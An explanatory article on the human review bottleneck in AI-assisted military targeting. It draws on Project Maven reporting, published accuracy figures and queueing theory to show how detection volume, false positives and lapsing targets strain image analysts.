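# The analyst bottleneck in AI-assisted targeting

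## Where people check what the machine finds

AI-assisted targeting uses software to search military imagery and other sensor data for things a commander may want to attack. The software marks what it finds, and a person, usually an image analyst, accepts or rejects each mark. An analyst bottleneck forms when marks arrive faster than people can judge them.

In a hypothetical case, three analysts divide up a satellite picture of a rail yard on which software has drawn 240 boxes around objects it has labelled military vehicles. Some of the boxes contain tanks, while others contain grain lorries or the shadow of a crane. At one minute per box, the analysts need an hour and twenty minutes to check them all, but a new picture with just as many boxes arrives every forty minutes. By the time they finish the first picture, some of the vehicles have driven away.

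### Detection, nomination and target

Each yellow box is a detection, a mark that software puts on an image or other sensor data to show that an object of interest may be there. A nomination is a proposal to consider something for attack, based on one or more detections and other intelligence. A target is an object or person that people have checked and approved for possible attack. A single convoy, filmed by a drone and photographed by a satellite, can produce dozens of detections but only one nomination, which may not be approved.

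Official usage of "target" is looser. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a manual for targeting across the American military services, applies the word to anything that serves the adversary and is under consideration for action. The manual therefore uses other terms to distinguish the stages. An "emerging target" is a detection worth evaluating, and a "candidate target" is still in development and not yet validated. "Nomination" can mean either that staff propose a thing for development at the start or that commands propose it, after validation, for the list of things to attack in a given period.

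Published figures also use "target" inconsistently. The headline of Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* counts targets per hour, while the think-tank report quoted in the article sets a goal of 1,000 "tactical decisions" an hour. The reporter Katrina Manson explains in Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, that American officers helping Ukraine in 2022 passed on what they called "points of interest", a label that fell just short of the legal definition of a target. A daily total of "targets" in a news story may count boxes on a screen, proposals, approvals or explosions, and these totals can differ enormously.

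### From sensor to strike

American doctrine divides targeting into deliberate targeting, which produces planned attacks, and dynamic targeting, which deals with things that turn up during current operations, usually within a 24-hour period. A lorry that may be carrying a ballistic missile is a typical case for dynamic targeting, and following one through the process the Joint Chiefs of Staff lay out shows what people do at each step.

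Before collection begins, the commander sets priorities and the criteria for identifying a target, intelligence staff pick out areas where launchers might deploy, and collection managers help turn those needs into a plan for the sensors. There have generally been more requests for such collection than sensors to meet them.

Detection comes next. A drone passes over and software draws a box around the lorry. The first sign may also come from an aircraft's targeting pod, a radar warning receiver or special forces on the ground.

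At image review, an analyst looks at the box and decides what is in it. The lorry may match something that planners already intend to strike, or it may be a new potential target that either needs quick action or can wait for deliberate planning. The analyst may also need to keep looking, discard the detection, or enter the object on the no-strike list of things that law or the rules of engagement protect. If the lorry still looks like a launcher, the team focuses more sensors on it to confirm its identity, refine its position and estimate how long it will remain open to attack. Someone then has to keep it in view. If the team loses track of the lorry, they usually have to go back to locating it, and sometimes to finding it.

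Target development is slower desk work. Analysts open an electronic folder on the object and record what it does for the enemy, which parts of it matter and where a weapon should hit. For a precision weapon, a certified analyst measures the aimpoint in three dimensions. Intelligence agencies can add a second opinion on what the object is, which the manual calls vetting. In 2018 the Joint Chiefs were already treating vetting as optional and advising against requiring it for every target, because doing so "significantly strains" the agencies' capacity and draws effort away from the riskiest cases.

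Legal and civilian-harm checks overlap with this work. A validation board, or operations staff when time is short, confirms that attacking the lorry fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Military lawyers advise. Trained staff estimate the harm to nearby civilians and buildings from the weapon under consideration. Under the manual, the decision to attack cannot rest on a casualty estimate alone. A case expected to exceed the regional command's criteria goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

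For planned attacks, the commander then approves, rejects or amends a ranked list. The lorry requires a single decision, which the commander often delegates to a subordinate. The general standard of diligence is the same in dynamic targeting, but the staff may know less about the object when the decision is made.

Controllers send the strike order to a crew or battery and watch for changes, and identification of the object continues until the weapon is used. After the strike, analysts confirm where the weapon hit, make a first estimate of the damage and may recommend another attack.

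The U.S. Army's *Army Targeting* (2023) divides its version of this work into four steps: decide, detect, deliver and assess. The Army wrote the manual while shifting from counterinsurgency to large-scale combat (war between large, well-armed forces), which involves far more targets per day. Every check in the sequence above has to work at that volume.

### When watching was the slow part

For most of the history of aerial reconnaissance, the bottleneck came before this checking step, because cameras collected more than people could look at. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones filmed around the clock and nobody reviewed the footage, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

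Watching video was also poor work for analysts. In remarks reported by AIwire (2017), Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then a senior Pentagon intelligence official, described analysts staring at video for 6 to 11 hours at a time and compared their job to that of photographic interpreters in the Second World War. Shanahan said they spent 80 percent of their time on such mundane tasks. An analyst who did see something typically typed it into a spreadsheet by hand, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Algorithmic Warfare Cell Gets Its First Mission* (2017). In Bateman and Manson, Manson describes a case in which five people watched a screen all day and still missed a lot. Trajectory Magazine's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017), reporting on a speech by Shanahan, described hiring 1,000 more analysts as neither realistic nor feasible.

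In 2022 the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. At that rate, keeping up with Maxar alone would take about 31,000 analysts (85 times 365). The 85-year figure is an executive's estimate for which CSIS gives no working, and it assumes that somebody wants every picture examined, which no commander does. It is still a useful guide to scale, and the supply of imagery keeps growing. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the American government, expects that the volume of geospatial intelligence data could triple over five to ten years, according to its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*.

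Gathering data also took up analysts' time. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven, recalled in an interview quoted by CSIS that his colleagues spent about 97 percent of their time getting the data together and 3 percent analysing it. This is an estimate from memory, but it explains why the project ended up building a display as well as a detector.

### Project Maven

*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), drawing on Manson's book about Project Maven, recounts that the project began with a demonstration. One of Cukor's colleagues paid a San Francisco start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video, so that a white dot appeared whenever a specific object came into view. This impressed Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, who set up the project team in a memorandum of 26 April 2017, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare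 Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (Department of Defense, 2017). The team's first job was to find 38 classes of objects, chosen mainly for the fight against the Islamic State, for a workforce that the Department of Defense described as increasingly overwhelmed by data, including millions of hours of video.

The first field trial, in Somalia, went badly. The software assessed each video frame separately, so the mark on an object vanished when the model missed the object in one frame and returned when the model detected it in the next. The software also "was picking up everything", Manson says in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026). When software marks everything, analysts still have to search the footage themselves, and the marks clutter the screen. The analysts found the flicker distracting and soon stopped using the software.

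Maven then sent someone familiar with watching drone video to sit with the analysts and adjust the display. One question was whether to mark a person with a box or a filled blob. A blob could hide what the person carried on a shoulder, possibly a weapon, which the reviewer needs to see. Opinion began to change when the software detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen, though more than half of its detections were then wrong, according to Kraus.

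Google supplied some of the early algorithms and was also meant to build a map display similar to Google Earth for military use. After employees protested in 2018, the company decided not to renew its contract. Cukor took the idea for the display to Palantir, a data-analysis company, whose prototype was chosen over rivals and became the Maven Smart System. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing the system for targeting in 2020, and Maven started training models on satellite photographs as well as drone video.

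The Maven Smart System puts data from many sources on one map. In 2024, the version used by US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, according to a count by Manson that CSIS cites. Computer-vision models mark possible targets in drone or satellite imagery with yellow boxes. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a box, sees which aircraft or other weapons are near, and compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user then orders the attack and watches the result in the same program. The Pentagon's chief AI officer said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine systems, and that people moved detections between them by hand. That month, the deputy secretary of defense ordered that the software become a program of record, with its own place in the defence budget.

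People still validate the software's labels inside the system. CSIS calls this step quick and straightforward and argues that the system can speed decisions without loss of rigour, but the evidence CSIS offers is about output and staffing. An analyst may validate a label quickly because it is easy to confirm or because they haven't really checked it.

### The slow step moves

Maven took over much of the searching. Shelby Pierson, a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, writes in *Sensing the Threat* (Pierson 2026) that analysts on the project moved from exhaustive scanning to supervisory work focused on decisions.

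US military doctrine from 2018 already gave a reason to expect trouble with human checking. In it, the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe finding, fixing, tracking and assessing as steps that depend heavily on sensors, while deciding on an attack and carrying it out depend on labour, forces and decision-making. They warn that the deciding step can take a long time because it has so many requirements to satisfy. Better detection shortens the search but leaves most of those requirements in place, and it produces more objects that have to meet them.

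The judgments left to people are often harder than those the software automates. The software can correctly mark an object as a tank without identifying the model. Pierson notes that this is often enough for general analysis, but that targeting may require telling a T-72 from a T-90, both Russian-made tanks, because the difference can matter legally and for the risk of escalation.

Few public timings exist for the separate steps, so the case that judging has become the slow part rests on this reasoning and on testimony. GZERO Media (2026) reports Manson's view that AI has sped up the "find and fix" steps while the ability to verify or cross-check is quietly eroding. Citing a mistaken strike in the war in Iran, Defense One (2026) similarly argues that the process now moves faster than people can validate its steps. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, presents the same speed as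 a gain. In a statement quoted in *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), he said AI turned work of hours or days into seconds and promised that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot, but he did not say how long they would have to make it.

The move is also incomplete. Pierson says American intelligence and defence organisations still rely heavily on manual scanning. Pierson is arguing for faster adoption and so has a reason to stress the lag, but also ran analysis at the agency concerned. Many analysts therefore still face the old shortage, with more pictures than they can watch, while units that use Maven heavily face the new one.

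The new shortage of reviewers does not always cause a queue. One officer in Manson's book described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Kraus cites the remark as a sign of how small the human role can become. A reviewer working at that pace may have no backlog, so an empty queue is weak evidence that checking has kept up with the machine's output.

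## How many detections arrive, and how many are wrong

To tell whether checking has kept up with the software, an outsider would need to know how many detections reach reviewers each hour and how many of them are wrong. Neither number seems to be public for any American unit. Officials have instead released totals, goals and comparisons.

### Detections in store and detections per day

Maven reportedly holds 1 billion stored detections, and one official described seeing 850 million on logging in. These are almost certainly running totals. The best evidence is *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (Whitworth, 2025), in which Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), spoke of "the millions of detects we get a day". He would be unlikely to say "millions" if 850 million arrived in a single day. At two million a day, 850 million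 would take about fourteen months to accumulate.

These detections come from NGA Maven, the image-analysis part of the project, which Breaking Defense's *AI 'unchained'* (2025) distinguishes from the Maven Smart System. People cannot look at all of them, since reviewing two million detections a day at one second each would take about 556 hours, or 70 eight-hour shifts. Whitworth said the agency was using AI to help sift the detections, so software helps choose what people see as well as detecting objects in the first place. How many detections reach a reviewer each day depends on that sifting and on which areas and kinds of object the reviewer has asked for.

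The stored total also overstates the number of objects. A drone camera that records 30 frames a second takes 1,800 pictures of a lorry in one minute, and software that processes each frame separately can mark the lorry in every one. Better software links those marks into a single track, but a satellite pass the next morning may start another, and running a second model on the same picture may add a third. False detections repeat too. A boulder that looks like a bunker will probably look like one on every pass. Five marks on one spot are therefore weak confirmation if they all come from similar models run on similar pictures.

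Limited computing power used to slow the flow of detections. In Breaking Defense's *'Success begets challenges'* (2024), Whitworth warned that detections and models were both "way up" while computing capacity was the same as in 2017, and that the system was starting to slow down. By May 2025, Whitworth reported that latency, the time the models take to process what they receive, had improved by 80 percent in a year.

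Coverage has grown as well. Robert Work, who set up the project, recalled at the same 2024 conference that seven-person teams used to get through about 15 percent of the video from Predator drones, and the rest went to waste. He wanted software to look at all of it, which would be nearly seven times as much footage from the same drones. Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says* reports that analysts sorted through 40 percent more imagery in a year with the software's help. Without a growth figure for detections, outsiders can't tell whether that was enough to keep up with them.

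### Targets and decisions

Counts of targets are much smaller, and most are goals rather than totals achieved. In February 2026 Army Times reported that American commanders preparing for a large war in Europe wanted to handle at least 1,500 targets a day. Brigadier General Steven Carpenter, who gave the figure, said the force must "develop, maintain custody, and pass" that many in 24 hours, which means gathering intelligence on each one, keeping track of it and passing it to a unit that can fire on it. The number draws on the war in Ukraine, but Carpenter chose it so that the force could dominate an enemy rather than match one. It is a planning requirement, and no unit has reported meeting it.

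Probasco (2024) explains in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that the Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour includes decisions to dismiss targets as well as to choose them. It therefore measures something different from the European figure. A unit that kept up this pace all day would make 24,000 decisions, sixteen times the European figure. The two numbers are compatible if most decisions are dismissals, or if 1,000 an hour is the rate for only the busiest hours.

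Officials have also claimed a rise from under 100 targets a day to 5,000. According to The Economist's review of Katrina Manson's book, *The AI that transformed American warfare* (2026), an NGA official told Manson that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, had made targeting five times faster and allowed the United States to identify and hit 5,000 targets a day. A fivefold gain implies a starting point of about 1,000, so the earlier rise from under 100 to about 1,000 must have had other causes.

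The 5,000 is best read as a claim about capacity, because American forces hit only 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, according to Bateman and Manson, and that was an all-out opening day. The claim also doesn't include an error rate, so readers can't tell how many of the 5,000 would be correct.

### Twenty staff against two thousand

The best-known staffing figure comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System. Participants practise every step from finding possible targets to firing at them, beginning with simulations and ending with live rounds against practice targets. Probasco reports that the corps, with roughly 20 people, matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. Many regard the 2003 cell as the most efficient in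 American military history. Whitworth repeated the comparison in 2025 and said the smaller team could even outperform the 2003 cell.

The comparison is hard to interpret because Probasco does not define "performance", which could mean targets per hour, minutes from sighting to shot, or the share of targets correctly identified. The research team interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, without attributing quotations, and watched one development exercise. They studied how the Army built the system and deliberately left out operational detail. General Michael Kurilla, an early champion of the project at the corps, judged its progress by the efficiency of targeting, which suggests that speed and output mattered most.

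Some of the saving may come from handling data faster rather than judging images faster. With the Maven Smart System, staff no longer have to move data between systems by hand, which Rear Admiral Liam Hulin of Central Command, quoted by Breaking Defense, said left a lot of room for error. The exercise is decent evidence that 20 people can move as much information as a much larger staff once did, but weak evidence about how well they check it, especially since a practice range has no crowded civilian roads or enemy deception unless the organisers add them.

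Still, the smaller team's size and the Army's two aims give a rough idea of the time available. If 20 people share a thousand decisions an hour, each person makes 50, which allows 72 seconds per decision. Fifteen hundred targets spread evenly over a day is about 63 an hour, which allows about 19 minutes of one person's time per target. These times hold only if all 20 people are on duty around the clock and do nothing else. If they covered the day in two shifts, the times would halve.

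Nineteen minutes is a reasonable time for one decision, so when Colonel Jeffrey Pickler told reporters that 1,500 targets a day was "beyond the human scope", he was probably including the work that comes before approval. If people looked at 20 detections for every target that survives, a ratio invented here for illustration, 1,500 targets would mean 30,000 detections a day, with less than a minute for each.

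Targets also arrive unevenly. If half of the day's 1,500 came in two hours because an armoured division had started to move, the 19 minutes per target would shrink to about three. A daily total of targets doesn't show the volume of raw detections or the peaks, which are what strain analysts.

### Why most detections can be wrong

The number of detections people must check for each real target depends heavily on how rare real targets are. In another invented example, software examines 100,000 objects an hour along a stretch of front. Most are cars, farm machinery and sheds, and 1,000 are military. The software catches 90 percent of the military objects and wrongly marks 2 percent of the rest as military.

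Suppose targeting software scans 1,000 military objects and 99,000 civilian ones. It correctly marks 900 of the military objects and wrongly marks 2 percent of the civilian ones, or 1,980. Reviewers receive 2,880 detections, of which 31 percent are correct. Most detections are wrong, even though the software wrongly marks only 2 percent of civilian objects, because there are 99 civilian objects for every military one.

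The software gives each possible detection a confidence score and reports only those above a threshold. Suppose its operators raise the threshold until the software detects 70 percent of the military objects and wrongly marks 0.2 percent of the others as military.

| Per hour (invented figures) | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Military objects caught | 900 | 700 |
| Military objects missed | 100 | 300 |
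| False detections | 1,980 | 198 |
| All detections | 2,880 | 898 |
| Precision | 31% | 78% |

The higher threshold removes 1,982 detections an hour from the reviewers' workload, of which 200 are real. Losing one real object for every nine false ones removed may be acceptable when the objects are supply lorries, but not if any of the 200 is a missile launcher about to fire. The roughly 900 detections an hour that remain are still a lot for a small team.

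Pierson, the former NGA analysis director, writes that American intelligence agencies have little doctrine for handling confidence scores. If so, whoever configures the software may be the one who chooses between the two columns.

A single accuracy figure would hide the difference between the columns. In the example, the software classifies 97.9 percent of objects correctly at the lower threshold and 99.5 percent at the higher one, while software that marked nothing would be right for 99 percent.

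Precision also changes from place to place while the software stays the same. If a share *p* of all objects is military, and the software catches a share *c* of those and wrongly marks a share *f* of the others, then

precision = *cp* / (*cp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

The lower threshold gives a precision of 83 percent at a depot where one object in ten is military, but only 4 percent in a town where one in a thousand is. Both figures assume that the software errs at the same rates in both places, an assumption that favors the software. Precision measured on a test range full of tanks is therefore a poor guide to what a reviewer will see over a city.

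The example also simplifies the task by starting with a list of objects. Real software first has to find the objects in the image. In an interview with The Cipher Brief, Whitworth compared this job with airport face recognition, in which a face fills about 80 percent of the camera's view. An object of interest in a satellite image fills about 0.02 percent, and somebody is often trying to hide it. The software can make false detections anywhere in the rest of the image.

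### Measured accuracy

Published measurements are few and mostly old. According to The Economist's review, Maven's first algorithms labelled clouds as flying school buses in Somalia in 2017, and the next year in Afghanistan the software mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings. The review also includes a case in which an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a drone strike. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it found the man in under a second. This is only one clip, and the review does not give the number of false detections Maven made elsewhere in it.

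The most quoted test figures date from 2024. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting by the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. The summary does not explain whether 60 percent is the share of real objects that Maven found or the share of its labels that were right. These two measures can differ widely, as in the invented example, where they were 90 and 31 percent.

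The figures are dated, since developers have had two years to retrain the models. The analysts' score deserves as much attention as the software's. If 84 percent was typical, the analysts who check the software got about one object in six wrong.

In Ukraine, according to The Economist's review, Maven still made ten false detections per square kilometre well after the Americans had begun using it there. The figure presumably comes from Manson's book, and the review does not give its date, the sensor or the kinds of object involved. At that rate, reviewers would face 1,000 false detections in a square ten kilometres on each side. The review does not give the number of correct detections, so the share that were correct is unknown. If the software correctly detected 50 tanks in that square, about 5 percent of its detections would be right, whereas if it correctly detected 2,000 military vehicles,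 most would be.

For 2025 and 2026, neither NGA nor the Army seems to have published an accuracy figure for Maven. NGA lists "improving the accuracy of our models to meet or exceed human" performance among Maven's achievements but gives no numbers. In a 2025 speech, Whitworth called distinguishing combatants from non-combatants the most vital thing in targeting, then said the best way to judge the year was by how quickly the models ran. Speed is easier to measure and to discuss in public, but it doesn't show whether a detection is correct.

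Whitworth also announced that the agency had accredited two models, one of them in use in NGA Maven, under a new scheme for setting standards. He gave no pass mark or error rates. Accreditation implies that someone is testing the models, though the results may be classified.

Image recognition has improved a good deal since 2024, and Maven may well be far better than 60 percent by now, but outsiders can't confirm it. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that Maven's introduction made targeting more accurate. That finding is about strikes rather than detections, and strikes can go wrong for many reasons besides detector errors.

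### Unfamiliar ground

Any single accuracy figure would also be misleading because the models do much worse in places unlike those in their training data, which for Maven was heavily weighted towards deserts. According to The Economist's review, the models' success rate fell from 70 percent in Afghanistan to 30 percent in the Philippines because people there stood in front of green jungle instead of yellow ground.

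The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* lists snow among the reasons for Maven's mixed results in Ukraine. Manson says in Bateman and Manson that the early models were not adapted to Ukraine, to snow or even to tanks. The American team collected more satellite pictures, called its suppliers and had the algorithms retrained overnight, partly on images of the long Russian column heading for Kyiv. The team had more than 1,500 algorithms to choose from in 2021 and 2022, and narrowed them to about two dozen for use in Ukraine.

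The models can adapt, given data and people to label it. During Scarlet Dragon, soldiers noticed that an algorithm's performance had slipped as the weather changed, and they worked with the developers to improve it. Probasco credits a 90-day cycle of development and testing, with the programmers close at hand. A team accepting detections quickly might not notice such a drop in performance.

Retraining also takes up analysts' time, which is already short. One algorithm may need 10,000 accurately labelled images, and analysts are among the people who can label them. In 2024 Whitworth predicted trouble if the NGA asked its analysts to spend 15 percent of their day labelling. In an eight-hour day, that would leave 72 fewer minutes for reviewing. Pierson adds two institutional obstacles. Classification rules often keep developers from getting the images they need, and approval procedures freeze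 a model at the version that passed.

At sea the models have had less success. Maven's developers tried to adapt algorithms used to find objects such as tanks in satellite imagery to run on drones and recognise Chinese warships. The adapted algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson says automatic target recognition on these drones has not been successful so far, although this is partly due to late deliveries and the difficulty of fitting software to many kinds of drone.

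### Wrecks, camouflage and decoys

The algorithms in Ukraine also struggled with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. The Economist's review does not specify whether the algorithms missed the wrecks or marked them as working tanks. The second error would matter more for reviewers. It is correct to detect a wreck as a tank, but nobody should fire a missile at it. Wrecks accumulate as a war goes on, and a reviewer has to recognise and dismiss each one, possibly on every new pass.

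An enemy can also try to fool the software. Camouflage causes misses, which never reach a reviewer. Decoys, such as inflatable tanks, cause false detections, and raising the threshold does little to remove them because the software gives a good decoy a high confidence score.

If the invented example also included 200 decoys, and the software marked them as readily as real vehicles, precision would fall from 31 to 29 percent at the lower threshold and from 78 to 67 percent at the higher one. Reviewers at the lower threshold would hardly notice the change among so many other mistakes. The drop is larger at the higher threshold, where reviewers may have grown used to detections being right.

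No test results for Maven against decoys appear to be public. Pierson warns that opponents modify their equipment and practise deception, so models trained on a fixed set of images can quickly become obsolete. An analyst looking at the same picture as the software may fall for the same decoy. Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that he looks for several overlapping sources before treating an identification as positive. An inflatable tank has no warm engine and sends no radio messages, so a heat sensor or a radio intercept might expose it. Getting that extra evidence takes time, and a real tank may drive off while the analyst waits.

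## How a review queue forms and what delay does

At the higher threshold in the invented example, the software sends reviewers about 900 detections an hour. Suppose 20 reviewers each spend two minutes on a detection. Each reviewer finishes 30 an hour, so the team's capacity is 600 an hour. Load is the arrival rate divided by capacity, here 1.5, and the team falls 300 detections further behind every hour.

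Queues also form at loads below 1, because detections don't arrive at even intervals. With 540 arrivals an hour the load is 0.9, and the team can keep up over a whole day. But at some moments more than 20 items need a reviewer at once, and the extra ones wait.

### Calculating the wait

Little's law, a basic result of queueing theory (the mathematics of waiting lines), links the length of a queue to the delay in it. Little and Graves (2008), in *Little's Law*, present both numbers as important measurements for anyone managing a service:

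items waiting = arrival rate × average wait

If 540 items arrive an hour and wait one minute on average, Little's law gives an average of nine items waiting. The law holds for any order of service and almost any pattern of arrivals, as long as the queue isn't growing or shrinking over the long run. An outsider could use it to work out a command's average wait from its queue length and arrival rate, if the command published them.

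Little's law cannot predict the wait from the number of staff. The standard tool for that is the Erlang C formula, which comes from telephone engineering and applies to a team that shares one queue. It uses these quantities:

- *λ* is the arrival rate, in items per hour.
- *μ* is the number of items one reviewer finishes per hour.
- *c* is the number of reviewers.
- *a* = *λ*/*μ* is the average number of reviewers the work keeps busy.
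- *ρ* = *λ*/(*cμ*) is the load, which must be below 1.

The chance *P* that a new item finds every reviewer busy and has to wait is

*P* = *T* / (*S* + *T*), where

*S* = 1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*ᶜ⁻¹/(*c* − 1)!

*T* = *a*ᶜ / (*c*! (1 − *ρ*))

*S* adds up the relative likelihood of every state in which at least one reviewer is free, and *T* does the same for the states in which nobody is. The average wait is then

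*W* = *P* / (*cμ* − *λ*)

The denominator of that fraction is the team's spare capacity. At 540 arrivals an hour, *a* is 18, *P* is 0.55 and spare capacity is 60 items an hour. The average wait is then 0.55/60 of an hour, or 33 seconds, and by Little's law about five items are waiting on average.

| Arrivals per hour (invented) | Load | Chance of waiting | Average wait | Items waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
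| 480 | 0.80 | 26% | 8 seconds | 1 |
| 540 | 0.90 | 55% | 33 seconds | 5 |
| 570 | 0.95 | 76% | 1.5 minutes | 14 |
| 588 | 0.98 | 90% | 4.5 minutes | 44 |
| 594 | 0.99 | 95% | 9.5 minutes | 94 |
| 900 | 1.50 | no steady state | grows | grows |

### Why the trouble comes late

The average wait depends on spare capacity, so a small rise in arrivals adds much more delay when the queue is near its limit. Going from 480 to 540 arrivals an hour adds 25 seconds to the average wait, while going from 588 to 594 adds five minutes. Spare capacity is 60 items an hour at 540 arrivals but only 12 at 588, where six more arrivals use up half of what is left.

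A supervisor gets little warning of this. At 540 items an hour, there are usually only a few on the screen, and each reviewer is idle for about six minutes in the hour. If two of the 20 reviewers leave, capacity drops to 540 and the load reaches 1. The load also reaches about 1 if the average review takes 13 seconds longer, perhaps because haze has made the pictures harder to read.

Some waits are also much longer than the average. The chance that an item waits longer than *w* hours is *P* times e^(−(*cμ* − *λ*)*w*), according to a derivation in *Spatial Prefix Caching for Wireless Edge LLM Inference* (2026), which applies the formula to computing on phone networks. At 588 arrivals an hour, about one detection in eight waits more than ten minutes.

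Sharing a queue greatly shortens waits. If each of the 20 reviewers had a private queue and received 27 items an hour, the load would still be 0.9, but the average wait would be 18 minutes instead of 33 seconds, because some reviewers would sit idle while others had items waiting. Large teams can therefore run closer to capacity. In an example from the textbook *Introduction to Queueing Theory and Stochastic Teletraffic Models* (2013), only 26 percent of arrivals wait when 1,029 servers have enough work to keep 1,000 busy, a load of 0.97. Specialisation lengthens waits because fewer reviewers can share each queue. If only two reviewers in a command can tell one class of warship from another, and they run at a load of 0.9, their items wait about eight and a half minutes.

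### Bursts and recovery

At 900 arrivals an hour the formula no longer applies, but subtraction gives the backlog. After four hours the team has received 3,600 detections and judged 2,400, so 1,200 are waiting. The team judges 600 an hour, so a detection that joins the back of the queue at that point will wait two hours.

Recovery takes much longer than the burst. If arrivals fall back to 540 an hour, the team gains only 60 items an hour on the backlog and needs 20 hours to clear it. A second burst within that time lands on top of what remains of the first. The general rule is

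recovery time = backlog / (capacity − arrival rate)

so a team that runs at a load of 0.9 on a normal day has very little with which to recover from an abnormal one.

A team can fall hours behind even when its average daily load is below capacity. Suppose a team can review 600 detections an hour, and 900 an hour arrive for four hours and 360 an hour for the other 20. The daily average is 450 an hour, a load of 0.75, but the wait reaches two hours by the end of the burst, and the team needs another five hours to catch up.

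A satellite pass creates a small burst of work. If one picture an hour brings 300 detections at once, the average load is only 0.5, but the last detection waits 28 minutes and the average wait is 14. If the same 300 arrived at random times through the hour, almost none would wait. Drones can also deliver their data in batches. Russian jamming forced Ukraine to fly many of its drones on pre-set routes and download the data when they returned, often hours later, according to an Economist report on findings by the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank. The target might have moved by then, so such footage can be out of date before it joins a queue.

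Uneven review times also lengthen queues. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models office work in which software produces drafts and people check them. For a queue with one server, it gives John Kingman's approximation, in which the wait is proportional to (*A* + *R*)/2. *A* is the variance of the gaps between arrivals divided by the square of the average gap, and *R* is the same ratio for review times. Erlang C assumes that both equal 1. Engineers often apply the same factor to teams as a rough guide.

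Even an accurate average review time is not enough to predict a queue. Suppose 19 detections in 20 take one minute to judge and the twentieth takes 21 minutes. The average is still two minutes, but *R* rises to 4.75 and the waits nearly triple. At 540 arrivals an hour, the wait is about a minute and a half, and at 588 it is about 13 minutes. In an example calculated by Bartolucci and Vivo, AI assistance cuts the average task from 60 minutes to 51 but still lengthens the queue at low and moderate loads, because a few tasks come back for long repairs.

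### When detections lapse

The discussion so far has assumed that every detection stays in the queue until an analyst reviews it, but in practice a detection lapses when the object moves or the information ages. Military researchers have studied this problem since well before AI-assisted targeting. *Servicing Impatient Tasks That Have Uncertain Outcomes* (Gaver and Jacobs, 1999), written at the US Naval Postgraduate School, puts mobile targets in the same class as callers who hang up and emergency patients who may die.

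Lapse keeps a queue from growing for ever, since a longer queue loses more items. Above a load of 1, the share lost is

(*ρ* − 1) / *ρ*

according to *Fluid Models of Many-server Queues with Abandonment* (2009), which treats the items as a continuous flow. At a load of 1.5 this is one third. If every detection in the example loses its value after an hour, the team judges 600 an hour in time and loses the other 300. The formula does not contain the length of time before an item lapses. If detections stayed useful for two hours, a team under sustained overload would still lose a third of them, and its queue would be twice as long.

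A queue also loses tasks at loads below 1. Gaver, Jacobs and Samorodnitsky (2003), in *Modeling and Analysis of Uncertain Time-Critical Tasking Problems (UTCTP)*, simulated a single server facing tasks that vanished after four time units on average. The server dealt successfully with 85 percent of them at a load of 0.08 and 74 percent at a load of 0.8. They argue that the military should aim to serve as many tasks as possible in time rather than to keep queues short. A short queue may mean that most of the items in it have expired.

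The order of review determines which detections a team loses. During a long overload, a team that takes the oldest first and discards lapsed items reviews detections just before they reach the one-hour limit. Under the same assumptions as Erlang C, a team that takes the newest first reviews two-thirds of detections, after an average wait of 12 seconds, and never reaches the rest.

The four-hour burst gives a fuller comparison, again with arrivals falling to 540 an hour afterwards and every detection lapsing after an hour.

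| Order of review (invented figures) | Detections not judged in time | Time since arrival of items under review as the burst ends |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest first, judging everything | 7,200 | 80 minutes |
| Oldest first, discarding lapsed items | 600 | 60 minutes |
| Newest first, discarding lapsed items | about 1,150 | seconds |

In the first row, reviewers are reaching detections that are an hour old by the time the burst has lasted three hours. From then until the queue falls below 600, every detection they review has already lapsed, so they spend 12 hours working at full capacity on detections that no longer matter. Discarding lapsed items prevents most of the loss.

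Oldest-first review with discarding loses fewer detections than newest-first because it leaves more unexpired detections to review in the quieter period. That advantage depends on the sharp one-hour limit. *Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues* (2010), a study of human operators judging camera feeds and similar tasks, assumes that items lose value continuously as they wait. Under that assumption, a detection judged at 59 minutes may be worth very little, and newest-first looks much better.

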